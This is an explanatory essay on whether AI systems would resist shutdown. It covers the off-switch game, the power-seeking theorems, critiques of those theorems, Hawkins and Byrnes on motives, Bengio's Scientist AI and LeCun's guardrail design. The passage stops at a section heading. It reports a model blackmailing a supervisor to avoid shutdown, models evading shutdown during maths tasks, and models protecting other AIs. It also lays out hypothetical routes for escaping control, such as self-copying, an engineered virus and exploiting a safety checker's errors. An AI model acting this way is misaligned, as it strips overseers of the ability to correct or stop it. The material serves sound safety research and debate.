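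Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan. A robot with limited powers would be taking a great risk, because people might retaliate, and one with unlimited powers could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the example as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. With Zador's force field, the robot would not need to attack anyone, but people would still lose control of it.

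Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share our values. Russell said that companies did so all the time, citing social media software that maximised clicks. He saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it. Richard Mallah, who took Russell's side, added that there were too many caveats to write them all into an objective.

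LeCun thought the social media example supported him, because Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, when the side effects became clear. Russell said this proved his own point, since a competent company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, which made the mistake Russell expected and could correct it because its software did nothing to prevent the correction.

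LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered fossil-fuel companies as a counterexample. Nobody created them to endanger humanity, but in his view they had anticipated global warming for decades and outwitted everyone who tried to restrain them. LeCun argued that people have long used laws to control companies and governments, which are more powerful than any individual. He expected machines to be easier to control because engineers can change their objectives directly.

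By the end, the two sides had moved closer. Zador agreed that alignment was important and unsolved, but considered killer robots a distraction from more serious problems. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving alignment, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio was hopeful about research, but worried that as AI systems and companies gained power, their mistakes would do more damage and leave less time to react. Russell still wanted researchers to stop building machines with fixed objectives.

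LeCun closed by listing points on which he thought they might agree, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that people could not modify.

He was right about where the disagreement lay, but his comparison with brakes leaves out the difficulty, because a car gains nothing by disabling its brakes. If instrumental convergence is correct, a machine that pursues a goal gains something by preventing people from changing that goal, since it would stop pursuing the original goal if they succeeded.

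LeCun also argued that the discussion was premature. He said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could find new strategies in the real world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did find such strategies. But his observation that AI systems train in advance and then carry out their tasks without regard to the training objective is still true of most language models in use. It complicates Russell's example of a robot that calculates how to get the most reward.

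### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. With nothing to outweigh that gain of 0.01, it will disable the switch.

Russell is right that this robot needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. But its designer can easily prevent that, as LeCun says, because the robot gains only 0.01 by disabling the switch, and any larger penalty would outweigh the gain. The small gain also fits LeCun's claim that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones.

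A longer job gives the robot a stronger reason to disable its off switch. Suppose it is to make one coffee each morning for 1,000 mornings, with a 1% chance each time that someone will switch it off for good before it starts. It can expect to make about 99 coffees if it leaves the switch alone, and all 1,000 if it disables the switch at the start. To deter it, a one-time penalty for disabling the switch would now have to outweigh the value of about 901 coffees. LeCun's point that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee arrives helps only with jobs that end soon.

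Even an enormous penalty works only if it covers the right actions. If the robot loses a million points for touching the switch, it can lock the kitchen door instead. Designers could penalise everything that makes shutdown less likely, including locking the door, but that would also penalise the robot for not spilling the coffee, because people are less likely to switch off a robot that works well.

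LeCun can reply that nobody needs to list the forbidden actions. He said during the exchange that part of the objective should be trainable, so that people could teach a machine to behave much as they teach children. He has since developed a design for AI with built-in guardrails. A robot trained on enough examples might learn that locking the door is as bad as disabling the switch. It is harder to know whether it would also learn that methods its trainers had never thought of are just as bad.

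### A robot that gains by leaving its switch alone

Russell's solution was to make the machine unsure of its objective. He and three colleagues at Berkeley had already worked out a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In it, a robot wants whatever a particular person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. When considering an action, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to either allow the action or switch it off.

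Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +40 or −20 to the person, who knows which. Shutdown is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +40 | If the action is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 40 | −20 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait for a person who errs a third of the time | 26.7 | −6.7 | 10 |

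If the person never errs, waiting is worth 20 and acting is worth 10. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the person will use it only to prevent harm, which is also the robot's goal. If the person errs with probability e, waiting is worth 20 − 30e, which is better than acting as long as e is below one third. If the person decided by flipping a coin, waiting would be worth only 5, so the robot would do better to act at once.

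This depends on the robot's uncertainty. Suppose it has learned enough to be 95% sure that the action is worth +40. Acting at once is now worth 37, and waiting is worth 38 − 39e, so the robot should wait only if the person errs less than about 2.6% of the time. If it were completely sure, any chance of human error would give it a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

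They also consider people who err mostly when little is at stake, and robots whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve. The robot gains more by waiting when the curve is wider and when the person's decision follows the action's true value more closely. It gains less as its best guess moves away from zero and the person becomes more likely to overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, on the ground that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic.

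Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure of what people want, because a robot that never learned this would accept correction but be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the robot can learn what the person wants only by waiting for a decision. If it had other ways to find out, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

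The game answers LeCun's question about how people could keep a powerful machine correctable, but it assumes the robot already wants what the person wants. If training had produced inner misalignment, the robot would learn nothing about its own goal from the person's decision, and it would again have a reason to disable the switch.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The coffee robot is one example, and Zador could fairly ask how typical it is. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, was working on that question when the Facebook argument began. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how many of an agent's possible goals would give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

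They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the garden. The states are worth 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which is which, so there are six ways to assign the rewards. An agent that wants the highest average reward in the long run will go to the state worth 3 and stay there. That state is "off" in two of the six cases, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. If there were 1,000 states to settle in, it would accept shutdown in only one case in 1,000. Nothing in the example makes being off unpleasant. The agent usually avoids it because there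 are many other states that could be worth more.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. They start with any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. When the agent could settle somewhere other than "off", at least as many of the shuffled versions make it best to avoid shutdown as to accept it. By the same reasoning, most ways of assigning rewards to the states of Pac-Man make it best to avoid an immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

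"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, and shows that keeping options open often increases it. The definition alone doesn't make seeking power optimal. In one small example, moving to the position with more power is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

The theorems make the demanding assumptions that the agent knows exactly which state it is in and chooses perfectly. For the shutdown result, the agent must also be completely patient, so that only its long-run average reward matters. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the assumption of perfect choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that similar tendencies appear in a wide range of decision-making methods, including any based on the expected utility of outcomes.

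The step from counting goals to predicting behaviour is harder to defend. Developers don't choose rewards at random, so a goal can be rare among all possible goals and still be the one they aim for. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their own results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But they thought designers might find it hard to specify rewards that avoid the problem.

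Turner later called the 2019 argument "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have debated how likely it is, given what we believe about the objectives an AI might have, that seeking power is the best way to achieve them, or that the AI learns to seek it. He also pointed out a logical error in the article's subtitle, which inferred that AI has no survival instinct because it didn't evolve. Even if evolution produces such an instinct, something else might produce it too. But he thought Zador and LeCun were right to ask why, if people choose the objective, it must be one that rewards seeking power.

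He has also since criticised his early work's assumption that a reward function describes what an agent wants. He now considers this a misconception, because a network trained with reward need not end up wanting reward. If he is right, counting reward functions gives little idea of which goals a trained system will have.

### Would a machine act on such a reason?

An agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Even people who do pursue money usually stop far short of trying to control the world. The standard argument for existential risk depends on AI systems pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity,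 and Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems establish much weaker claims.

He also reports a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. If we assume little about an AI system's designers, instrumental convergence holds only for keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. It does not hold for gaining power over other people. This weakens the argument for a takeover more than the argument about off switches, since an agent that wants to keep its options open still has a reason to avoid shutdown.

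Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Current AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. He grants that a superintelligent system might understand morality and not be moved by it, but says proponents must argue for this rather than assume it.

The bank example is also a problem for the argument from evolution. People's scruples about robbery come partly from evolution and partly from upbringing. If AI has no drive to dominate because it did not evolve, it has no evolved sympathy for people either. It would have to get that sympathy from training, and proponents of the risk argument doubt that training will reliably provide it.

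Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that what matters is whether an AI would refuse to shut down when staying on would cause an existential catastrophe. Earlier arguments did not address this. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that Thornley's model leaves out the request to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that something is badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would take it seriously. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog sometimes disobeys, but not in ways that threaten his life.

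Dogs are a favorable example for Thorstad because people have bred them for thousands of years to get along with humans. Training might do the same for AI, but his reply works only if it does.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to include training in their model. They assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour during training. In a new situation, most of those reward functions could favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that training teaches lessons that carry over to new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one before. This is a strong objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely. A smaller worry remains that present training may include too little practice at shutting down on request,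 and Thorstad thinks proposals to include more are sensible.

Thorstad is less keen on training agents to have no preference about how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent has two moves but can press a button to get three more, which lets it reach more coins. An agent trained this way chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. He thinks this is a lot to give up without better evidence that AI systems will resist shutdown when it matters.

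### Tests on present models

The best-known test came out in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 4. As Thorstad recounts, Lynch and colleagues gave the model access to fictional emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It did this without anyone giving it a survival instinct. But the scenario supplied both a threat and an obvious way to escape it, so the result is little guide to how a model would behave in ordinary use. The model may also have been imitating how a person would act in such a story, since it had learned from text written by people, who do have a survival instinct.

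In 2026 Schlatter and colleagues published a less dramatic test. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in about nine runs out of ten.

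Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no instruction to let the shutdown interrupt it. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance almost disappeared in GPT-5 and o3. Grok 4 still resisted in most runs, and its resistance almost disappeared only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

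Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then gave three leading models clearer instructions. When they told the models to let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down so they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, this explanation should have made them resist more. Confusion about conflicting instructions better explains their behavior.

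Thorstad is also cautious because none of the models would have done any significant harm by carrying on, and one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion. The resistance that continued despite clear instructions came mostly from Grok 4. He sees the results for most of the other twelve models as possible evidence against widespread resistance.

He is right that the test doesn't reveal a hidden wish to survive, but Russell's coffee robot had no such wish either. The models behaved much as the robot would, carrying on with the task when their instructions gave them no reason to stop. Adding a clear instruction usually prevented this, as LeCun would expect. With Grok 4, the experimenters had to strengthen the wording several times before it worked, which they could do safely because a failed first attempt did no harm.

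Tests also differ in what they count as resistance. Schlatter and colleagues looked at whether a model carried on working. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) grades a fine-tuned model on how it responds when told it will be shut down, deleted or replaced. Pleading, bargaining, asking for a backup copy and refusing to confirm acceptance all count as resistance, even when the model is polite, but expressing sadness or saying goodbye does not. A model that asks for a backup but does nothing to prevent the shutdown would fail this test, and one that passes might still ignore a shutdown notice in the middle of a task.

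None of these tests covers the case that matters most to Thorstad, in which an AI is about to cause a catastrophe and people ask it to stop. Researchers can't create that situation safely, but they can run harmless tests that give models more to lose by stopping and better ways to avoid it. However, a model that recognised that it was being tested might behave differently outside the test.

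## Can a brain-like machine be intelligent without having motives?

Zador and LeCun infer from evolution that a machine could be intelligent without any drive to dominate. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins bases a similar claim on the anatomy of the brain. He thinks one part of the brain does the thinking and other parts supply the motives.

The neocortex is the thinking part of the brain. It is a wrinkled sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick and the size of a large dinner napkin when spread flat. Hawkins credits it with nearly everything people call intelligence, including language, mathematics and engineering. He calls the rest of the brain the "old brain". He writes that a crocodile has a brain much like ours but no proper neocortex, yet it can still care for its young and find its way around.

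Hawkins thinks the whole neocortex learns by a single method. Its circuits look much the same in the regions for sight, touch and language, and blind people use their visual regions for other purposes. The human neocortex grew within a few million years, which was long enough for one circuit to be copied many times but probably too short for many new ones to evolve. If he is right, engineers could build AGI by finding that method and ignoring most of the brain's complexity.

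The neocortex learns a model of the world, which Hawkins compares to a map. People can use a map for good or ill, but it "has no motivations on its own". He imagines a hungry animal whose neocortex finds two routes to food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them. Older parts of the brain associate tigers with danger and reject the second route. A machine with only a neocortex would know about the tigers but have no motive to avoid them.

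From this Hawkins concludes that the standard case depends on "two improbabilities". The first is that a machine would obey one request and then ignore all later ones. He argues that designers have to make a deliberate effort to give a machine motives, and he sees no reason for them to give it that one. The second is that the machine could command enough resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. Hawkins thinks this would require controlling most of the world's communications, production and transport. A machine in charge of nuclear weapons could try blackmail instead, but launching a missile already requires several people, as a safeguard against human blackmailers.

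### A useful machine needs something to judge its plans

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, credits Hawkins with first getting him interested in the idea that neuroscience could lead to AGI. In his 2021 review of the book, he accepted most of its account of the brain, including the separation of motives from intelligence, but rejected the chapter on risk.

Byrnes's objection starts from Hawkins's own remark that nobody would want to send a team of robots to build a colony on Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. Robots that build things need a part that does the old brain's job of approving some plans and rejecting others. Byrnes calls this part the Judge, and he thinks the whole difficulty is deciding what to put in it.

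The Judge can't be a second intelligent machine that understands Mars, because that machine would need motives too, and the designers would face the same problem again. Byrnes therefore assumes that the Judge is a fairly simple program written by people. But a simple program can't work out what a colony needs. Suppose the colony needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that has run out. The robot must favour plans that lead to a lubricant, but the Judge has no concept of lubricants.

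In Byrnes's solution, which he believes the brain also uses, value spreads backwards from goals to means. The Judge starts with a high value for the colony. When the intelligent part imagines an oxygen machine helping to produce a colony, the Judge records that pattern of activity as good too, without information about what it represents. The gear gains value next, and then the lubricant. If the colony is worth 100 and each step passes back 90% of the value, the oxygen machine is worth 90, the gear 81 and the lubricant about 73. The robot will now work hard to find a lubricant, although nobody programmed it to care about one.

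### Two ways the Judge can go wrong

Outer misalignment arises when the rule in the Judge differs from what its designers want. Byrnes imagines putting a machine in charge of a company. Shareholders threaten to sue unless its Judge approves only of a higher share price, and its owner gives in because the machine isn't very capable yet. For a year or two it makes good business decisions. But it keeps learning, and eventually finds that it could break into the stock exchange's computers and set the price to infinity. People would undo this, so it secretly copies itself across the internet and hires freelancers for odd jobs, such as mixing chemicals and posting packages, that together produce a new pandemic virus.

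Byrnes anticipates the obvious objection that share price is a stupid goal. He asks what the goal should be instead and how anyone would write it as a program. Because the Judge doesn't understand the world, whatever people write will be a crude approximation of what they want, which is the problem Russell raises about incomplete objectives. Byrnes's story shows how this could end in disaster, without showing that disaster is likely. The story depends on a machine becoming vastly more capable while its owners notice nothing, and Grace's question about how large the error would be also applies.

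Inner misalignment arises when the values in the Judge's record diverge from the Judge's own rule. Suppose a ship brings the Mars colony all the oxygen it will ever need. Another oxygen machine would no longer help the colony, but the record still lists one at a value of 90, so the robot may go on building them. Experience would normally correct the record, but the robot might do something irreversible first, or it might have come to value the oxygen machines enough to resist the correction.

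Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as an example of inner misalignment. Hawkins's old brain supplies his motives, yet his book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he recommends doing so. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan this so enthusiastically and still not see how a machine might thwart the motives its designers gave it.

The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is his assumption that people would write the Judge by hand. A reader of the review suggested using a neural network that had learned to recognise good and bad plans, which would need no motives. Byrnes was open to this but wondered how anyone would train it, and whether they would show it 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it. AI companies have since developed this approach extensively. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model that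 predicts people's ratings is a learned judge, and it can recognise far more than Byrnes's simple program could.

A learned judge does not solve the problem of systems that deceive their raters. Systems can also win good ratings through flattery, as Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, and chatbots have learned to tell people what they want to hear.

### Why ignore the second request?

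Hawkins assumed that a machine would ignore later requests only if someone designed it to. Byrnes answers with a variation on Russell's coffee robot. You have sent the robot for coffee, then you walk over to ask for tea instead. The robot predicts that once it hears you, it will want only tea and will never fetch the coffee. Until then, its Judge still scores plans by whether they lead to coffee, so the Judge rejects any plan that includes hearing you and approves if the robot thinks of switching off its microphone.

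The robot ignores the second request even though nobody designed it to. To make it comply, someone would have to give it a different goal, such as "fetch the coffee unless I tell you otherwise". Byrnes agrees that designers should do this, but he worries that installing a goal may be a gradual, error-prone process, and that many slightly wrong goals would also give a machine reason to protect its goals. Hawkins's first improbability then depends on how precisely people can install motives, which neither man could say in 2021.

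Byrnes has a similar reply to Hawkins's suggestion that intelligent machines will have built-in safety features, like a car that brakes automatically when it detects an obstacle. Suppose engineers add a program that stops the machine from copying its own source code. If the machine has a reason to copy itself, it will look for a way around the program, and it is much cleverer than the program. Byrnes would install the program anyway, because it would help while the machine was still learning. But he expects the program to keep working in a highly intelligent machine only if the machine's motives also favour keeping it.

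Hawkins has a stronger case for his second improbability. He overstates how much a machine would need to control to escape human control, since one that had copied itself to computers in many countries would be hard to switch off even if it ran hardly any of the world's factories or transport. But defeating people would take much more than avoiding being switched off. In Byrnes's story, the machine does it with a virus and stolen military robots, which won't convince someone who doubts that a machine could do such things in secret.

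### What is left of the old brain and the new

Many neuroscientists dislike Hawkins's division of the brain into old and new parts. Birds and reptiles have a pallium, a structure closely related to the mammalian neocortex. Its cells are arranged differently, but there is some evidence that they connect in similar ways. One comparison of birds with primates found no obvious difference in intelligence between animals with the same number of neurons in these regions. So the "new" brain isn't very new, and it doesn't work alone. Supposedly old parts such as the thalamus and the cerebellum also contribute to thought, and both grew greatly during human evolution.

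Byrnes accepts all this but divides the brain differently. One part learns from scratch during life and includes the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of several other regions. The other part, made up of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, has built-in reactions. He argues that something has to be built in, because a system that learns from scratch has no basis for treating friends as good and lions as bad rather than the reverse.

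This version keeps the separation that Hawkins needs, but makes it harder to use. For example, Byrnes places the meaning of the thought "I really want to get out of debt" in the neocortex and the wanting in the striatum, a closely connected region deep in the brain. Both regions are on the learning side of his division. Another reader with a background in neuroscience went further, describing the brain as thousands of loops that run through old and new regions and control thoughts as well as movements. If that is right, engineers who copied only the neocortex would lose part of the intelligence along with the motives.

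The revised division also exposes a gap in Hawkins's account, which is how the brain makes most people care whether others like them. The brainstem might supply the motive, but it is too simple to detect whether you are popular, and the neocortex, which can work that out, supplies no motive. Somehow the two produce a strong social instinct, and Byrnes could find no explanation in Hawkins's book or anywhere else. He takes seriously the idea of giving machines human-like social instincts, perhaps with less jealousy and more sympathy, but in 2021 nobody knew how to program them.

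Other brain researchers reject the standard case without relying on Hawkins's anatomical argument. Blake Richards and Guillaume Lajoie, who work on both brains and neural networks in Montreal, wrote *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* for the magazine Noema in 2023 with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Dhanya Sridhar. They argued that AI doesn't fit the ways one species drives another to extinction, such as competing for resources or destroying its habitat, because AI depends on people for its power and hardware. This argument would apply even to a machine with dangerous motives, but only for as long as machines need people.

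Byrnes had replied to Richards in 2022, mainly about what "general" intelligence means. Richards doubted that the idea made sense, because no learning method can be best at every possible problem. Byrnes answered that a machine would need only to be good at the problems that come up in our world, as people are.

### Bengio's machine that only predicts

If motives and intelligence can be separated, people could try to build Hawkins's map and leave out the Judge. Bengio, who thinks the standard case is largely right, is trying to do this at LawZero, a non-profit research organisation he helps to lead. He calls the design Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes intelligence, goals and the means to act as dangerous when an agent has all three. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have no goals and little ability to act.

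A language model starts as a predictor of text. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that such a predictor has no goals but can easily acquire them through further training or through the way people use it. The text it learns to predict was written by people with goals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He suspects they learned this by imitation, because protecting another system doesn't obviously help a model with its own task, and people often protect others like themselves. That is plausible but hard to confirm. In his September 2026 essay, he also explains why agents with overlapping goals could gain by working together.

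LawZero's first remedy is to relabel the training data. If thousands of web pages claim that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model becomes more likely to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would instead learn the true statement that certain people wrote this at certain times. To explain why they wrote it, the model must also estimate during training whether the Earth is flat. Given the rest of the data, a false belief shared by a group explains the pages better than a flat Earth does. Users would then ask whether a claim is true and get a probability, whereas a language model would give them something a person might say.

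The second remedy is to keep the consequences of the system's answers out of its training. Self-fulfilling forecasts show why this matters. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the system publishes a forecast of 5%, because depositors stay calm, and a 99% chance if it publishes 99%, because they all withdraw their money. Both forecasts are correct once published. But if developers score forecasts by squared error, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, for the 5% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for the 99% forecast. A system trained on the results of its own forecasts could therefore learn to start bank runs, even though its developers rewarded only accuracy.

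*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is trained on a fixed set of data and never rewarded for what happens after it answers. The system can still reason about its own influence. For example, it can estimate how likely a bank would be to fail if the published forecast of failure were 5%, or 99%. A separate program, with rules people can inspect, then chooses which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such "what if" questions is still an open problem.

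### How likely is a hidden goal?

Removing the reward for influencing the world doesn't guarantee that training will never produce a system with a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability with a theorem:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If a huge number of randomly set up predictors were grouped by how badly each one does on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is ten million, the limit rises to 1%.

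The inequality follows almost directly from how the two quantities are defined, so the argument depends on whether both are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would require the system to understate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If a harmful plan needed 20 such mistakes, and each had an independent chance of one in 100, all 20 would occur in one case out of 10⁴⁰. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a system for the harm it could do.

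But mistakes that share a cause aren't independent, and a single hidden goal could produce all 20. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a pattern would be rare whatever caused it. They add that the system has to state the reasoning behind its considered answers, so a hidden goal would tend either to show up in that reasoning or to make the system's predictions worse. They grant that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. Someone who already worries about inner misalignment will probably think training could produce a hidden goal more easily than Bengio and colleagues suggest.

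The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues specify what relabelling the data must achieve but have no finished program that does it. LawZero describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or larger systems that use the predictor to act.

### Would anyone want a machine without goals?

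LeCun objected in early 2026 that anything useful has an objective. His own designs have always included one. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) describes an agent that acts to satisfy a module measuring its "happiness". Some parts of the module are permanently fixed, and others can be trained. The module is very similar to Byrnes's Judge. According to a transcript in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun later told an audience in Paris that AI needs systems that can plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective".

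People on opposite sides of the risk debate sometimes agree on this question. LeCun, a sceptic, agrees with Byrnes that a useful machine needs something like motives, but is much more confident than Byrnes that engineers can get them right. Bengio, a proponent, agrees with Hawkins that intelligence can exist without motives, but thinks today's training methods produce them anyway.

Taken literally, LeCun's claim is too strong. A weather forecasting program is useful even though it has no preference about the weather. Scientist AI does have an objective in the narrow sense that its training pushes it towards accurate probabilities, but it is supposed to have no preference about how the world turns out.

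Byrnes's work contains a better case for LeCun's view. Byrnes was once enthusiastic about machines that only predict, but gave up on them partly because he came to doubt that they would be very capable. To solve a hard problem, a person has to break it down, choose which ideas to pursue and abandon the ones that aren't working. Byrnes thinks that people learn these habits because some thoughts lead to reward and others don't, and that a machine trained only to predict might never learn them.

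Fornasiere and colleagues offer a partial answer by pairing the predictor with a second component that suggests hypotheses and lines of argument. There is no need to limit how creative these suggestions are, since the predictor checks them. Even so, if two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI would average their predictions, whereas a human scientist would want to run an experiment.

People could also turn the predictor into an agent quite easily, by asking which action was most likely to achieve some goal, taking that action, and asking again. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a related problem, using the example of someone asking how to cure cancer. The answer might be a plan that involves building an AI agent to do it. The predictor would have no wish to see the agent built, but the person who asked might build it.

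Bengio suggests that, in the short term, companies could use the predictor to check the actions their existing agents propose and block any that are too likely to cause harm. Later, he hopes to build agents from the predictor itself by asking it how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal safely.

An agent searching for the best plan will also, in effect, search for the predictor's mistakes. Suppose it considers a million plans, 100,000 of them harmful, and the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. Ten harmful plans get through. If one of them scores best on the agent's goal, the agent will choose it, even though the predictor catches 99.99% of harmful plans. Bengio proposes having the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that it can reject plans when its estimate is low. This would help with wrong answers that the predictor rates as unreliable,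 but not with those it rates as reliable.

In January 2026, Bengio said the research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). But critics cited by Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, think Scientist AI may come too late to matter because the most advanced AI is improving so fast and costs so much to match. Bengio later told CBS News that LawZero had moved to shorter-term goals because dangerous systems were arriving sooner than he had expected.

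Even if the first intelligent brain-like machines had no motives, later ones might, because companies and their customers want machines that do things. Byrnes doubted that people could agree to stop at machines that only predict unless they had conclusive proof that agents would cause a catastrophe.

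## Can developers build in safeguards and correct failures as they appear?

In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other. After the first crash, engineers made dozens of changes to address the causes they suspected. The second crash came about two weeks after the planes returned to service. Investigators then put a Comet in a water tank, repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate thousands of flights, and found that the metal tore at the corner of an opening. Manufacturers changed how they designed and tested cabins, and flying became one of the safest ways to travel.

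Many people who reject the standard case expect AI to become safe the way airliners did. Engineers had no theory that guaranteed safe flight before the first airliner took off, and they didn't need one. They only had to find and fix each fault before it did more harm than society would accept. Cars and nuclear reactors have a similar history. If this works for AI too, Russell's worry about choosing the right objective in advance matters much less, because developers can get it wrong and try again.

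Companies also have a commercial reason to make AI systems controllable, because an agent that ignores instructions or deletes its user's files is a bad product. Developers can combine several imperfect safeguards, as nuclear reactor designers do. If three safeguards each miss one failure in a hundred, and their misses are independent, only one failure in a million gets past all three.

LeCun adds that people are "not stupid enough" to give a machine great power without first testing it thoroughly in sandboxes, according to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023). A sandbox is a sealed-off computer environment in which a program's actions should affect nothing outside.

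### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun calls his proposal "objective-driven AI". The machine uses a world model to predict the outcome of each possible series of actions. A cost function gives each predicted outcome a number, lower for better outcomes, and the machine searches for the plan with the lowest cost. Guardrails are constraints on this search, so the machine rejects any plan that breaks one, however well it would do the job.

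Suppose a household robot has to carry a pan of boiling water to the table. The direct route takes 10 seconds and passes a toddler on the floor, while the long way round takes 25. If the robot were designed only to save time, it would walk past the toddler. With a guardrail against bringing hot water within a metre of a person, it would predict that the direct route breaks this rule and go the long way. It wouldn't have to scald anyone first, which is an advantage over training a machine by letting it make mistakes. But the guardrail works only if the robot's world model predicts correctly and the robot can recognise what it must avoid, and many harms are harder to recognise than boiling water near a toddler.

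LeCun described the cost function in a 2022 paper. It has a fixed part, the "intrinsic cost", which works rather like pain and pleasure. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) collects all the paper's specific details about this part. It might make a robot uncomfortable when its battery is low, curious about new situations, pleased by human company and praise, and unhappy when people are in pain. A second, trainable part, called the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

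LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be "immutable", so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour, and he rules out "external modifications" too. That is hard to reconcile with his view in 2019 that people must be able to update a machine's objectives when bad effects appear. He may have meant only that the machine and outsiders should be unable to change the intrinsic cost. If he meant that nobody should be able to change it, developers couldn't correct their own mistakes in it.

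### What should the cost function contain?

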